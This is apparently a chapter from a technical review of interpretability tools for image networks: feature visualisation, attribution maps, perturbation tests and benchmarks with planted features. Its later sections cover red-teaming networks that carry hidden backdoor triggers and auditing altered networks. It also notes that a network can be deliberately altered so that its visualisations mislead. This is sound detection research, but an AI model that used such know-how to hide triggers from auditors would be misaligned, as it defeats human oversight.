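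h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

where z is the feature's activation in that patch, w is its direction and γ is the factor by which they multiply it. With γ = 0 the feature disappears, and with γ = 2 it doubles. They change only the patches where the feature is most active. A separate network, trained to rebuild pictures from such activations, then turns the result back into an image.

In one example, the photographs that activated a feature most strongly showed birds with pale tails, so the feature could have represented the tail's colour, its position, or flight. Increasing the feature's activation turned the tail bright white, which favoured colour as the explanation.

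To test whether such reconstructions help, Gu and colleagues used pairs of photographs that look alike to the vision model but activate the feature very differently. They chose 1,000 features for each combination of model and dataset, with five pairs per feature. The judge was a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, which had to say which photograph activates the feature more. These are its results for three of the four datasets with DINOv3, in per cent correct:

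| Explanation given to the judge | NABirds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Strong photographs and reconstructions | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Strong and weak photographs | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Strong and weak photographs and reconstructions | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

When the judge already had strongly and weakly activating photographs, adding reconstructions improved its accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.4 and 1.8 points. With 5,000 pairs, an accuracy near 74% has a standard error of at least 0.6 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. The consistency of the gains is stronger evidence than any single one. In all eight combinations, adding weakly activating photographs to the strong ones helped more than adding reconstructions. Both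 additions show the judge a contrast, but the photographs take almost no effort to find.

These figures aren't comparable with the human ones because the judge isn't a person and the pairs are deliberately similar. There was also no condition without an explanation, so we can't calculate how much accuracy the explanations added in total.

The reconstructions can also be wrong. Gu and colleagues fed the altered images back into the vision model to see whether the feature had changed as intended. The patch features used in this test moved in the right direction only 64.4% of the time. Features that describe the whole picture, which they steered by changing a combination of patch features, did so 87.0% of the time. In the remaining cases, the change shown in the image had the opposite effect on the feature, or none.

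### Strong activations and ordinary ones

Borowski and colleagues deliberately made their task as easy as possible, to find an upper limit on how much the images help. They had 50,000 photographs to choose from, and every strongly activating query image was among the top 110 for its channel. Predicting which of two such extreme pictures a unit prefers is compatible with knowing little about the pictures in between. For example, two units might have these activations:

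| Picture | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 10 | 10 |
| Striped fence | 8 | 1 |
| Clear sky | 0 | 0 |

Both units have the same strongest and weakest pictures. A participant who chooses the zebra over the sky is right about both units, even without knowing that A responds to stripes and B mostly to zebras. Only a question about the fence would test whether the participant knows this difference.

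In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested people on a harder version of the task for two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on 400 million pictures. They kept the same reference images but chose less extreme query images. When the stronger query image came from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy fell close to chance with feature visualisations as references and dropped sharply with photographs. Accuracy with photographs fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where they didn't test feature visualisations.

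An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than all but 10,000 images in a collection of a million. Feature visualisations therefore stopped helping much well before the query images became typical of the network's inputs.

Some of this drop would occur even if people had roughly the right idea of the unit, because a slightly wrong idea causes more mistakes when the two activations are closer together. The harder task might also be unfair because units could respond to something different at lower activations. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations form a single peak that tapers off smoothly, and concluded that the unit probably behaves similarly across this range. The shape of the distribution is weak evidence for that, because Unit A's activations for zebras and fences could easily merge into one smooth curve.

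The units that people found easiest to predict with extreme query images were not reliably the easiest with less extreme ones, so a high score on the easy task is also a poor guide to the harder one.

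## Where the maximising image departs from the unit's ordinary behaviour

People's predictions got much worse once the query images became less extreme, so a feature visualisation evidently leaves out part of a unit's ordinary behaviour. This can happen in three ways. The unit may respond to different things at moderate activations than at its maximum. It may respond to several patterns, and the search shows only one of them. Or the maximising image may activate the unit through parts of the network that photographs hardly activate.

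### Moderate activations

In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) plotted ResNet18's "Siberian husky" score for every photograph in the ImageNet validation set. The highest-scoring photograph belonged to the class "dogsled", and pictures with several dogs reached extremely high scores. Some pictures with snowy backgrounds also scored high, which Bykov and colleagues suspect is a spurious correlation. Someone who saw only the top picture might conclude that the score measures how many dogs are pulling a sled, which would be little help in predicting how the score separates a lone husky from a malamute.

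Bykov and colleagues avoid relying on one extreme photograph by splitting the set into 100 blocks of 500 and taking the photograph that activates the unit most from each block. This gives more variety, but the strongest of 500 photographs is typically still at about the 99.8th percentile of activation. They concede that describing a unit by its strongest inputs neglects inputs that activate it moderately or lower its activation.

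Zhou and colleagues generated images for one DINOv3 feature at increasing activations and found that the content changed. At low activations, the images showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often with no clear ball. At high activations, they always contained a prominent tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the images at the highest activations would call this a tennis-ball feature and would not expect an empty court to activate it.

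This is a single example, and the diffusion model that generated the images may have added courts because balls and courts occur together in photographs. But co-occurrence wouldn't explain why the court appeared without the ball at low activations. Looking at images from several activation levels is a fairly easy remedy, and with photographs it requires no search.

### Several patterns, one image

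Suppose that a unit computes

a = max(3u, 2v)

where u and v measure how clearly two different patterns appear in an image, from 0 to 1. In natural images, each pattern is either fully present or absent, and the two never occur together:

| Pattern in the image | Share of natural images | Activation | Contribution to the average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1% | 3 | 0.03 |
| v | 20% | 2 | 0.40 |
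| neither | 79% | 0 | 0 |

Pattern v accounts for 93% of the unit's total activity and for 95% of the images that activate it. But activity maximisation shows u, because the highest possible activation is 3 and only u can produce it. Once 3u exceeds 2v, the gradient for v is zero, so the search stops changing v.

The photographs that activate the unit most strongly are no better than the maximising image at showing its ordinary behaviour. In a collection of 50,000, the 500 photographs with u rank highest, so the top nine all show u.

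Some searches do find v. If the starting image has u = 0.3 and v = 0.6, then 2v is larger than 3u, and the search raises v to 1. It stops there with an activation of 2, because a small change in u has no effect. With random starting values between 0 and 1, this happens in a third of searches. But Erhan and colleagues kept only the strongest image from nine starts, so v is discarded whenever at least one start leads to u. A diversity term might recover v, though it can also produce variety unrelated to the unit.

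Other units add the contributions of different patterns. The unit 3u + 2v reaches its maximum of 5 when both patterns are fully present, so its maximising image shows both. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) notes that optimised images often mix unrelated objects, textures and patterns. Such a mixture doesn't show whether the unit activates only when all of them are present. The unit 5·min(u, v) has the same maximising image and maximum as 3u + 2v, but its activation is 0 when only one pattern is present, whereas 3u + 2v still reaches 3 with the first pattern alone or 2 with the second.

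Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) looked for such units in models that process pictures and text, by examining the 50 inputs that activated each neuron most. One neuron responded strongly to people in some pictures and to brackets in others. Another responded to doughnuts and carrots. It can be hard to tell whether a unit like this detects two patterns or one pattern that people have no word for.

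*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* gives each unit a score for how polysemantic it is. Another model converts the unit's example pictures into vectors that represent their content, and a clustering method divides them into two groups. The more the two groups' vectors differ in direction, the higher the score. The score depends on which examples are used. If they include only the pictures that activate the unit most strongly, the unit max(3u, 2v) would seem to detect a single pattern.

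Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures. Zhou and colleagues generated four images for each of 100 neurons and 100 sparse-autoencoder features, and had the language model GPT-5.4 rate each set's clarity from 1 to 4. The neurons averaged 2.24 and the features 2.90, and 28% of the neurons scored above 2.5, compared with 74% of the features. This fits the view that neurons mix more patterns than features do, but a clear set of images doesn't prove that a unit responds to only one pattern. Four strong images for max(3u, 2v) would all show u, so the set would look clear even though the unit also responds to v.

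### A different route through the network

An image can show the right object and still activate the unit in an unusual way. A "cat" score might add up the activations of 1,000 units in the layer below. A photograph of a cat might score 9, with 5 from a unit for paws and 4 from a unit for whiskers. An optimised image might instead score 20 by activating 100 other units by 0.2 each. We would learn little from the optimised image about how the network recognises cats in photographs.

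Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested for this in an ordinary, unaltered Inception-V1. They used class scores because it is clear what these should respond to. They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualisations for each with Olah and colleagues' method. Then they compared the activations in each layer for three kinds of pairs:

- two photographs of the same class
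- two photographs of different classes
- a photograph and a visualisation of the same class

They left out photographs that the network misclassified. For each pair, they calculated the rank correlation between the two lists of activations in a layer. They then rescaled the average for the visualisations:

similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average correlation between photographs and visualisations, s_diff is the average between photographs of different classes, and s_same is the average between photographs of the same class. A similarity of 1 means that a "cat" visualisation resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza does. If s_vis were 0.22, s_diff 0.20 and s_same 0.40, the similarity would be 0.1.

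The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Other measures of correlation showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level details such as edges and textures. But the similarity was also low in middle layers, which Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

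An ordinary change of dataset is not enough to explain the low similarity. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a new set with the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO, which contains none of those classes. In both collections, the network still processed photographs of the same class much more similarly than it did visualisations and ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. The visualisations may be so far from natural images that distribution shift does explain the result, but they would then still be a poor guide to how the network processes photographs.

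The low correlations may partly come from the layout of the images. Each correlation is computed over all the values in a layer, up to 802,816, so it depends on where each feature appears. A visualisation with the right paws and whiskers scattered over the image would get a low correlation even if it activated the right channels. Photographs of the same class also differ in layout, but photographers tend to put the object in the middle. Comparing channels without regard to position would show how much layout matters. The experiment also covers only class scores in one network and one visualisation method from 2017.

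Geirhos and colleagues offer the comparison as a sanity check for new visualisation methods. Failing it counts against a method, but passing it doesn't show that the images are accurate. They give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the unit doesn't respond to the cow. The photographs that activate the unit most strongly pass automatically because they are natural images.

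Strong image priors also make the check easier to pass. Görgün and colleagues guide their images with the statistics of activations from real photographs, so a good result would partly reflect what their method optimises. The check is most informative for methods that don't optimise anything similar to what it measures.

### What can be predicted from a maximum

A better search might find images that the network processes more naturally. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also ask what a perfect search could guarantee. They assume that we know the image that activates a unit most, the image that activates it least, and the activation for each. All pixel values and activations lie between 0 and 1.

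A decoder is any rule for predicting the activation f(x) for every other image x from these four facts. It can be a formula or a person's judgement. Geirhos and colleagues consider three goals: predicting f(x) exactly, predicting it within a given error, and predicting only whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

A decoder that ignores the images and always predicts the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than

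(f_max − f_min) / 2

By the theorem, no decoder can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any unit and any decoder, there is a unit with the same four facts as the first for which the decoder is wrong by at least this much on some image.

The proof needs only two simple functions. Take an image with one pixel, whose brightness x runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and these two units:

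f₁(x) = 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

f₂(x) = 1 − 2 · ReLU(0.5 − x)

The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1. The second rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Black gives both units their lowest activation, 0, and white gives both their highest, 1. The decoder receives the same four facts for both units, so it has to make the same predictions. But at x = 0.5 the first activation is 0 and the second is 1. Any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units, and saying whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum will also be wrong for one of them. (Because of the flat stretches, black and white are not the only extreme images. Giving these stretches a tiny slope fixes this and hardly changes the numbers.)

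Knowing more about the function can help, but it takes a great deal of knowledge:

| What we know about the function | Can we predict f(x), exactly or within a small error? | Can we predict whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It has a known limit on its steepness | No | Only if the limit is small |
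| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that predictability isn't guaranteed for the whole class, though particular functions may still be predictable. A limit on steepness helps because it rules out sudden changes between the known points. The functions f₁ and f₂ both have a slope of 2 where they rise. If we knew that the slope never exceeded 1, only the straight line f(x) = x could connect the two known points, and we could predict every activation.

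It may seem odd that even linear functions of several inputs fail. Consider two pixels, p and q, and the unit

f = w·p + (1 − w)(1 − q)

For every w between 0 and 1, the activation reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 1 and q = 0, and its minimum of 0 at p = 0 and q = 1. If both pixels are white, the activation is w, which could be anywhere in that range. Because the pixel values are limited, the search ends at the same extreme values whatever w is, so the maximising image shows only which pixel should be bright and which dark. If the image's length were limited instead and negative pixel values were allowed, we could work out w from the maximising image, as in the earlier two-pixel example. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the limits on pixel values or adding a penalty can make linear functions predictable.

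The theorem is a worst-case result because it allows any function in the class and measures the error on the worst image. A decoder could fail this standard and still correctly predict how most units respond to most photographs, so the theorem doesn't contradict the experiments in which people did better than chance using visualisations. Training may tend to produce units that match people's expectations. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, but they stress that nobody currently knows how to tell in advance which units do.

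Geirhos and colleagues expect similar results if the synthetic images are replaced with the photographs that activate the unit most strongly, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and differ everywhere else. Someone with access to a network can also deliberately alter it to make its visualisations misleading.

### The highest activation and the clearest image

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) provides a test of whether the strongest image is also the most informative when the search works well. TRIBE v2 predicts people's brain activity, as measured by fMRI, from what they see. It takes as input the internal activations of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, and predicts the response at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. For seven brain regions, Bladon and Bent optimised still grey images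 to raise the predicted activity inside the region above the average elsewhere.

They ran five searches per region with the same settings, storing the images as waves and adding only a mild penalty. They avoided generator networks, which might have added faces. Neuroscientists already know roughly what each region responds to, so there is something to compare the images with:

| Region | Known to respond to | What the images showed | Activation of the region | Strongest of the other six regions |
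|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small edges | Dense small edges | 0.155 | V2, 0.123 |
| V2 | Contours and textures | Similar to V1, with slightly more junctions | 0.138 | V1, 0.158 |
| V3 | Contours and textures over larger areas | Larger patterns | 0.179 | V4, 0.251 |
| V4 | Curves, parts of shapes and colour | Organised curves, 2 to 3 times the scale of V1 | 0.292 | FFA, 0.144 |
| MT | Motion | Streaks, as in a long-exposure photograph | 0.490 | FFA, 0.152 |
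| FFA | Faces | Eyes, noses and mouths | 0.339 | MT, 0.189 |
| PPA | Scenes and buildings | Parallel straight lines | 0.266 | V4, 0.132 |

The images match the known preferences quite well, especially for faces and motion. The streaks for MT are striking because the search could only produce still images. The results for the other regions are weaker. The V2 and V3 images activated a neighbouring region more than their own, and Bladon and Bent don't claim that the PPA images look like scenes. They also judged the images themselves, knowing what each region should prefer. The images show what activates the brain model, and we can't tell how a real brain would respond without showing them to people in a scanner.

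The face region shows that activation is a poor measure of how well an image represents what the region detects. The strongest image reached 0.339, while a photograph of a face reached 0.080 and a line drawing 0.039. Judged by activation, the photograph would be a much worse representation of a face than the strongest image. The fourfold difference is approximate because it comes from only one photograph.

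All five searches for this region produced facial features, but the clearest face that Bladon and Bent obtained did not have the highest activation. Allowing colour raised the activation only from 0.339 to 0.343 and added a fine texture and a pink and teal tint over the face.

Zhou and colleagues' clarity ratings also support this, with many more units. The three methods they compared had similar average activations, between 15.3 and 16.5. MACO had the highest, but the four human raters gave it only about 2 out of 4 on average. Zhou and colleagues' own method had a slightly lower activation but was rated about 2.9. The raters disagreed a good deal, and their average ratings for MACO included a 2.77 and a 1.02, but activation didn't predict the ratings.

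Researchers can use activation to reject failed searches, but not to rank successful ones. Zhou and colleagues also tried DEXTER, which searches for a text prompt for an image generator. For one feature, DEXTER's best image reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15, so its image didn't show what strongly activates the feature. An activation far above any that photographs produce is also a warning, because the unit never operates in that range on ordinary inputs.

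Bladon and Bent recommend choosing a representative image by looking at the results of several searches. This works for a region known to respond to faces. For a unit whose preferred feature is unknown, people would tend to choose the most familiar-looking image, which could hide an unexpected feature. Showing the images from all the searches avoids this.

### Visualisations as hypotheses

The images can still suggest hypotheses worth testing. Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for exploring a network but not for confirming what a unit does, and advise combining them with photographs and other methods.

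The maximising image sometimes suggests a hypothesis about a unit that the available photographs can't. Bykov and colleagues describe a unit in CLIP, whose training pictures are undisclosed. The unit's maximising image showed motifs from *Star Wars*. The ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most did not, because ImageNet contains no *Star Wars* pictures. One could test whether the unit responds to *Star Wars* by collecting such pictures, adding others with similar shapes and colours, and comparing the activations.

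*Probing the Probes* (2025) compares optimised images with natural examples for concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that are each meant to represent a known concept, such as "boat" or "horse". The images, optimised with random transformations to suppress noise, showed exaggerated features of the concepts and were consistent with the natural examples. The paper acknowledges that such images can be hard to interpret, and it is easier to see a horse in one when it is labelled "horse". Agreement between the optimised images and the natural examples is reassuring, but both could miss a second pattern.

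The result of testing a hypothesis about a unit depends on the choice of test pictures. Suppose the image for the unit max(3u, 2v) suggests that it detects u. A test using only pictures with u would confirm this, since they do activate the unit. In a random sample of 1,000 natural images, however, about 210 would activate the unit and only 10 of those would contain u. The hypothesis is correct about u but explains fewer than 5% of the images that activate the unit. The quickest way to discover this is to test random pictures that lack the proposed feature.

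The other option is to build networks whose visualisations are more reliable. The theorem suggests this is easier for simple functions, so Geirhos and colleagues checked whether people find more linear units easier to interpret. For each of 84 units in Inception-V1, they started from the 20 photographs that activated it most and ran the search for 512 steps. At each step, they measured how much the gradient changed direction, which would be zero for a linear unit. Units whose gradient turned less at the beginning were easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The relationship weakened when they included later steps, and a second measure, the distance of the search path from a straight line, showed no relationship (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call this very preliminary evidence.

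Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks are another candidate, because such resistance is linked to a tighter upper limit on steepness. In a ResNet-50 trained this way, visualisations and photographs produced more similar activations than in an ordinary ResNet-50, and for some units a photograph gave a slightly higher activation than the visualisation. The visualisations still looked clearly different from photographs. Training for robustness or linearity also produces a different network, so we can't use its clearer images to learn what a network already in use detects.

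## Both tools tried on models whose relied-on features are known

Researchers can plant features in a network by building or training it so that they know what it relies on, and then see whether a tool finds those features. This gives them a known answer to check the tool against, which ordinary networks lack.

### Checking that the network uses the planted feature

Putting a feature into the training pictures doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on synthetic pictures in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to affect the classification. The network classified every training picture correctly but used only the objects at the edge. An attribution map that ignored the centre would therefore have been faithful, but a benchmark based on the designers' intentions would have scored it as incorrect.

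Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoid this problem by making everything except the planted cue useless for predicting the label. They take photographs of two bird species, keep each label with probability r and swap it otherwise. They then add a cue, such as a watermark, to every picture that now has the positive label. A classifier that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the label no longer depends on the species, so a network that gets 95% of the test pictures right must be using the cue.

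Even then, the correct map isn't always obvious. Suppose positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could use only the top of the picture and output "negative" whenever there is no watermark there. The correct map for a negative picture would then mark the empty strip at the top. Zhou, Booth and colleagues therefore accept attribution anywhere a cue could have appeared.

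Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure reliance directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They add the cue to pictures that the network assigns to other classes, and count how often the answer changes to the class associated with the cue. They treat a network as relying on the cue if the answer changes this way more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it does so less than 10% of the time for every cue they tested.

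### Parts of a picture that cannot matter

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, instead make sure that certain pixels have no influence. They arrange four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid and pass each one separately through the convolutional layers and a final classification step of its own. The class score for the top-left photograph therefore depends on nothing else in the grid, and any attribution outside that photograph is a mistake. The bottom-right quarter contains another photograph of the same class, to test whether a method wrongly highlights it.

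The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct quarter, so a map that spreads it evenly gets 0.25. Plain gradients and integrated gradients scored almost perfectly on VGG11 and ResNet18. This was to be expected because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the whole grid before weighting the activations, so it wrongly marked both photographs of the class. RISE did well on about half the grids but produced noisy maps on the rest, because an irrelevant pixel gets credit whenever a random mask shows it together with relevant ones.

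The results were very different on an ordinary grid, where the network processes all four photographs together. The gradient methods spread their positive attribution almost evenly, while Grad-CAM did well. Blurring the integrated-gradients maps raised their score above Grad-CAM's on VGG11. On the disconnected grid, blurring lowered the score slightly because it moved attribution across the borders. Blurring can therefore help a map point to the right object while also assigning attribution to pixels that have no effect.

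Rao and colleagues didn't run the perturbation test on these maps. It should detect Grad-CAM's mistake, since many of the early steps would overwrite the second photograph of the class, which leaves the score unchanged. But RISE scored better than Grad-CAM on both deletion and insertion when Petsiuk and colleagues introduced it, and it still assigns importance to disconnected pixels, so a better deletion score than another method's doesn't rule out such errors.

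### The perturbation test against a known answer

Zhang and colleagues compared the perturbation test with a known answer. They set every weight of a 17-layer network by hand so that it counts the pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common one. To recognise the brightness value 127, for example, one group of neurons outputs 1 if the value is above 126, another outputs 1 if it is above 127, and the network subtracts the second output from the first. A pixel counts only if its red, green and blue values all match those of a target colour. Every pixel of a target colour therefore raises that colour's class score by the same amount, and the background has no effect.

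Another version of the model imitates distribution shift. Colours outside the design activate extra channels that have random connections to the counting layers, so these colours change the output unpredictably, as they might in a trained network.

They ranked attribution methods by how well their maps matched the relevant pixels, and compared this ranking with the ones from three perturbation tests. These are the rank correlations:

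| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

Distribution shift made all three tests less accurate, and insertion became useless. Earlier evidence for this problem came mostly from tests giving conflicting results. This experiment compared the tests with the correct answer, and their errors shrank when the reaction to unfamiliar colours was switched off.

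Even without the unpredictable reaction, deletion reached only 0.61. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues' measure uses the sizes of the attribution scores, while deletion uses only their order. If a map gives 9 points to each of ten relevant pixels and 1 point to each of 90 irrelevant ones, the order is perfect, but half of the attribution is on irrelevant pixels. Sensitivity-n also uses the sizes, which would explain why it agreed best.

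The replacement value mattered for the attribution methods too. Integrated gradients passed Zhang and colleagues' test when its starting image had the true background colour, a very dark grey (20 in each channel) that few people would distinguish from black. It failed when the starting image was black, because the background pixels then also change between the starting image and the picture, and can receive attribution. Covering parts of the picture also passed with the grey and failed with black.

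### Planted cues in trained networks

A hand-built network may differ from trained ones in ways that matter. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) therefore trained ordinary networks on computer-generated birds of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The training set also included birds with missing parts, labelled with every species they could still belong to, so removing a beak doesn't produce an unfamiliar picture.

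Hesse and colleagues recorded how far the class score fell when they removed each part, then compared the ranking of the parts by this fall with their ranking by total attribution. They called the agreement between the two rankings correctness. They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method, and correctness was a weakness of all of them. The methods tended to mark the important areas but didn't reliably show which mattered more. When Hesse and colleagues combined correctness with two other criteria, integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. The ranking of the methods changed from network to network, as it did in Duan and colleagues' perturbation tests, so unfamiliar pictures can't be the only cause of such changes.

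Hesse and colleagues didn't report how their ranking correlates with one from a pixel-by-pixel perturbation test. They also calculated their reference values by removing one part at a time, which can miss redundant evidence, such as wings and a tail that each identify the species. They acknowledge that the real network may not process each part separately.

In Zhou, Booth and colleagues' experiment, the cue was a watermark, a blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5 and kept the 70% that classified more than 95% of the test pictures correctly. Nearly all the attribution should then fall in the area where the cue can appear. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the area covered 40% of the picture, compared with the 40% that an even spread would have given.

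The maps marked a watermark more reliably when its presence was the evidence than when its absence was. They also tracked changes in reliance poorly. As a network becomes more accurate during training, it must be using the cue more, but the share of attribution on the cue rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. When Zhou, Booth and colleagues raised r, making the bird informative again, SHAP's share for the watermark fell as expected, but its share for the other cues showed no such trend.

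They didn't run the perturbation test on these maps either. Since they measured shares of attribution, a map could fail their test and still rank the pixels correctly. That explains less well why maps failed to respond to changes in the model's reliance.

### Twelve hidden triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of tool on networks with hidden triggers, features that make a network give a particular wrong answer. They planted twelve triggers of three kinds: a small image (a patch) pasted into the picture, a change in the whole picture's style, and an ordinary object in the scene. They confirmed that the network responded to the triggers. Patches produced the wrong answer in 92% to 98% of the test pictures, styles in 82% to 100% and objects in 31% to 43%.

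The test of attribution maps used only the pasted patches, with one in every picture. For a ResNet50 and a VGG19, it measured how well the maps from 16 methods correlated with the patch's true position. Only occlusion, which covers one region after another and records the change in the output, consistently beat an edge detector. Five other methods beat the edge detector on average, but not by much.

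Occlusion is closely related to the perturbation test. It works well on a single compact patch, because covering the patch removes the whole trigger and nothing else in the picture can replace it. Occlusion does worse when evidence is redundant, as in the earlier example with two copies. Casper and colleagues also warn that it has trouble with very small features, very large ones and groups of features.

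For image synthesis, they tested seven existing tools and two new ones, without giving the tools any pictures of the triggers. Four were versions of activity maximisation, which maximised either the score of the wrong class or the activity of ten neurons that strongly raised that score. These four stored the image either as waves, as in Olah and colleagues' method, or in a small network that draws it (a CPPN). Other tools searched for patches that would make the network misclassify a photograph when pasted into it.

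A hundred people judged the images from each tool. They saw ten images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each kind:

| Images shown | Pasted patches | Styles | Objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score, waves | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Class score, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
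| Inner neurons, waves | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Fooling patches from an image generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| All nine tools together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The first two rows maximise the same class score in the same network. Changing only how the image is stored raised accuracy on pasted patches from chance to 62%. Someone who used only the waves would have found nothing and might have concluded that the network was clean. Results also varied widely between triggers of the same kind. With the CPPN, 97% of people identified one pasted patch and 1% identified another.

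Maximising the class score helped more than maximising individual neurons. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons together usually recognise a trigger, and that images of single neurons add irrelevant features. No tool generally succeeded with the style triggers. The CPPN's 6% is worse than guessing, so those images seem to have led people towards wrong options.

Casper and colleagues also gave the images to CLIP, which matches images to text. Its average confidence in the correct answer ranged from 6% to 21%, depending on the tool, while people's accuracy with single tools ranged from 12% to 47%. Recognising a distorted object is apparently harder to automate than the forced-choice task, where DreamSim predicted people's choices well.

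They conclude that synthesis tools achieve more with less information, because attribution methods struggled even when the trigger was in the picture. Synthesis tools do need less, but the scores aren't comparable, since attribution methods were scored by correlation with a patch's position and synthesis tools by a choice among eight options. The synthesis tools also had help that an ordinary user lacks, because the search already targeted the right class out of 1,000 and people only had to recognise the trigger in a list.

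A strong trigger is also easy for activity maximisation to find, like pattern u in the earlier unit max(3u, 2v). A weaker spurious feature could stay hidden, as v does.

### Telling an altered network from a normal one

An auditor may not know which class to examine, or whether anything is wrong. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) asked whether explanations at least look different when a network is abnormal. They compared 24 altered ResNet-50 networks with 12 normal ones that differed from each other only in their random starting weights.

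They tested four attribution methods and Caricatures, a form of activity maximisation that starts from a photograph. A Caricature is an image that activates a layer as strongly as possible in the same direction as the photograph does. For each explanation, they calculated

anomaly score = average distance to the normal networks' explanations / average distance between those explanations

They measured distance with LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to people. A method detected an altered network if its average score over 50 photographs was higher than that of every normal network. The table shows how many networks each method detected:

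| Method | Stark anomalies (10) | Hidden trigger (6) | Spurious cue (4) | Missing class or blurred faces (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The stark anomalies came from changes such as training on very noisy pictures. Most of them also lowered accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so an auditor would have noticed them without using an explanation method. The subtle anomalies in the other three columns mostly left ordinary accuracy intact, and the methods missed at least half of the networks in those columns.

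Denain and Steinhardt then gave each method 40 normal pictures and 40 on which the altered network behaved unusually. They measured the probability that a random picture from the second group gets a higher anomaly score than a random one from the first; guessing would give 50%. For hidden triggers, integrated gradients reached between 94% and 99%, although it had detected only one of these six networks from ordinary photographs. Its maps evidently changed once the trigger was in the picture. Caricatures detected all six networks but, in most layers, were poor at identifying the pictures with the trigger.

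Integrated gradients reached 77% to 85% in three of the four networks trained with the spurious cue, a class number printed in the corner of training pictures. It fell to 42% in the fourth, the only one where every training picture had the number. Denain and Steinhardt found this surprising. One possible explanation is that this network processes even ordinary pictures strangely, so its maps look abnormal with or without the number.

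They designed the tests to be easy, so they regard a failure as strong evidence against a method and a success as weak evidence for it. One of the failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random sample of 50 photographs from 1,000 classes has only about a 5% chance of including the class left out of the network's training. But the methods also did poorly when given pictures of that class, with only 2 of 33 results above 70%.

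LPIPS is also an imperfect stand-in for a human auditor. A person might notice a small bright spot on a printed number even if the rest of the map looks normal, but usually has no set of 12 normal networks for comparison. Denain and Steinhardt point out that lacking such a set is a problem for anyone auditing a large new model.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

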